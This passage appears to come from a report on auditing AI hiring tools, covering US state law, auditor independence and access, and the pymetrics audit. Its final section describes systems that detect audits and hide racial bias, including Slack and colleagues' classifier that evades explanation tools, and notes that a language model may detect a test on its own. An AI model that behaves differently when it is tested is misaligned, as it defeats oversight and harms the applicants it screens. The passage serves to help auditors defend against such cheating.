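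A rule that combined the better parts of each column would be much stronger. The provider would set a margin in advance, an outsider would test the system against it, and applicants could read the result.

### Colorado and Illinois

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It originally required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required most users to carry out yearly impact assessments. Legislators then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider these duties. Many guides still describe the 2024 text, so an employer should read the current statute before planning its tests.

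Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It does not require an audit. Employers in Illinois have a strong reason to test their screening tools, but no rule specifies how they should do it.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

New York bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop it or have a financial interest in the company that uses or sells it. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

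The history of pymetrics shows why the terms matter. Before Bommasani and colleagues' work, the company funded outside researchers to examine seven of its models. They confirmed that pymetrics constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact, which is narrower than showing that the models had no adverse impact on real applicants. Because the people used in training may differ from those who apply, the finding could be true and 82 positions could still have adverse impact.

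For the later study, pymetrics agreed not to veto or edit the findings. It had 30 days to request the removal of confidential information, and it could start correcting problems before publication and have this noted in the paper. These are good terms for any audit. But the company could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when their access ended, so anyone who wants to check their results needs new permission from pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, or even from recording applicants' race. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access like the one the EU created for very large online platforms.

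An auditor's conclusions can't be stronger than the access behind them:

| What the auditor receives | What she can check | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A published summary | The arithmetic | Gaps hidden by pooling, and groups left out |
| Permission to submit test CVs | The effect of surnames and other signals | A different model for real applicants |
| Records of real decisions, with group data | Gaps in each job | Errors in the labels, and missing people |
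| The model, training data and staff | Why a gap arose, and which alternatives the vendor rejected | What recruiters do with the output |

Outsiders can sometimes find a gap between groups without the company's cooperation, but they can seldom find its cause. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook in France without targeting men or women. Napolitano reports that women made up 93% of the people who saw the advert for a preschool teacher and 6% of those who saw the one for a mechanic. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled that the way Facebook delivered job adverts was discriminatory. Meta rejected the French ruling, arguing that its system shows adverts to the people most interested in them. A rejected job applicant can't run a test like this, because she sees only her own result.

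### Systems altered to pass an audit

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. A vendor could similarly build a system that hides its bias when it detects an audit. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to do this against two popular tools that explain a model's decisions by feeding it slightly altered records. Their classifier discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial, so the explanations pointed mostly to the harmless rule. An auditor who submits 2,000 CVs in an unusual format on one afternoon makes the audit easy to detect.

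A vendor can also cheat without changing the software. Version 3 selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 380 of 1,000 from B. If the vendor gives the auditor 380 selected and 380 rejected applications from each group, both selection rates are 50% and the gap disappears, although every record is genuine. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company can choose such a sample so that it is hard to distinguish from an honest one. The auditor should therefore draw the sample herself, from the employer's records rather than the vendor's, and check that the totals match the number of people who applied.

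To find out whether she is testing the real product, she can replay old decisions. She picks 300 past applications at random, submits them to the version under audit, and compares the answers with the ones that applicants received. If the two versions disagree about 1% of applications, the chance of at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

This works for software that always gives the same CV the same answer. With a language model, she first has to measure how often its answers to repeated requests differ, and the model may detect a test without any help from the vendor. A replay also doesn't stop a vendor from changing versions the day after she leaves, so the employer's contract should let her repeat it without notice and require the vendor to store a hash of each model it puts into use.
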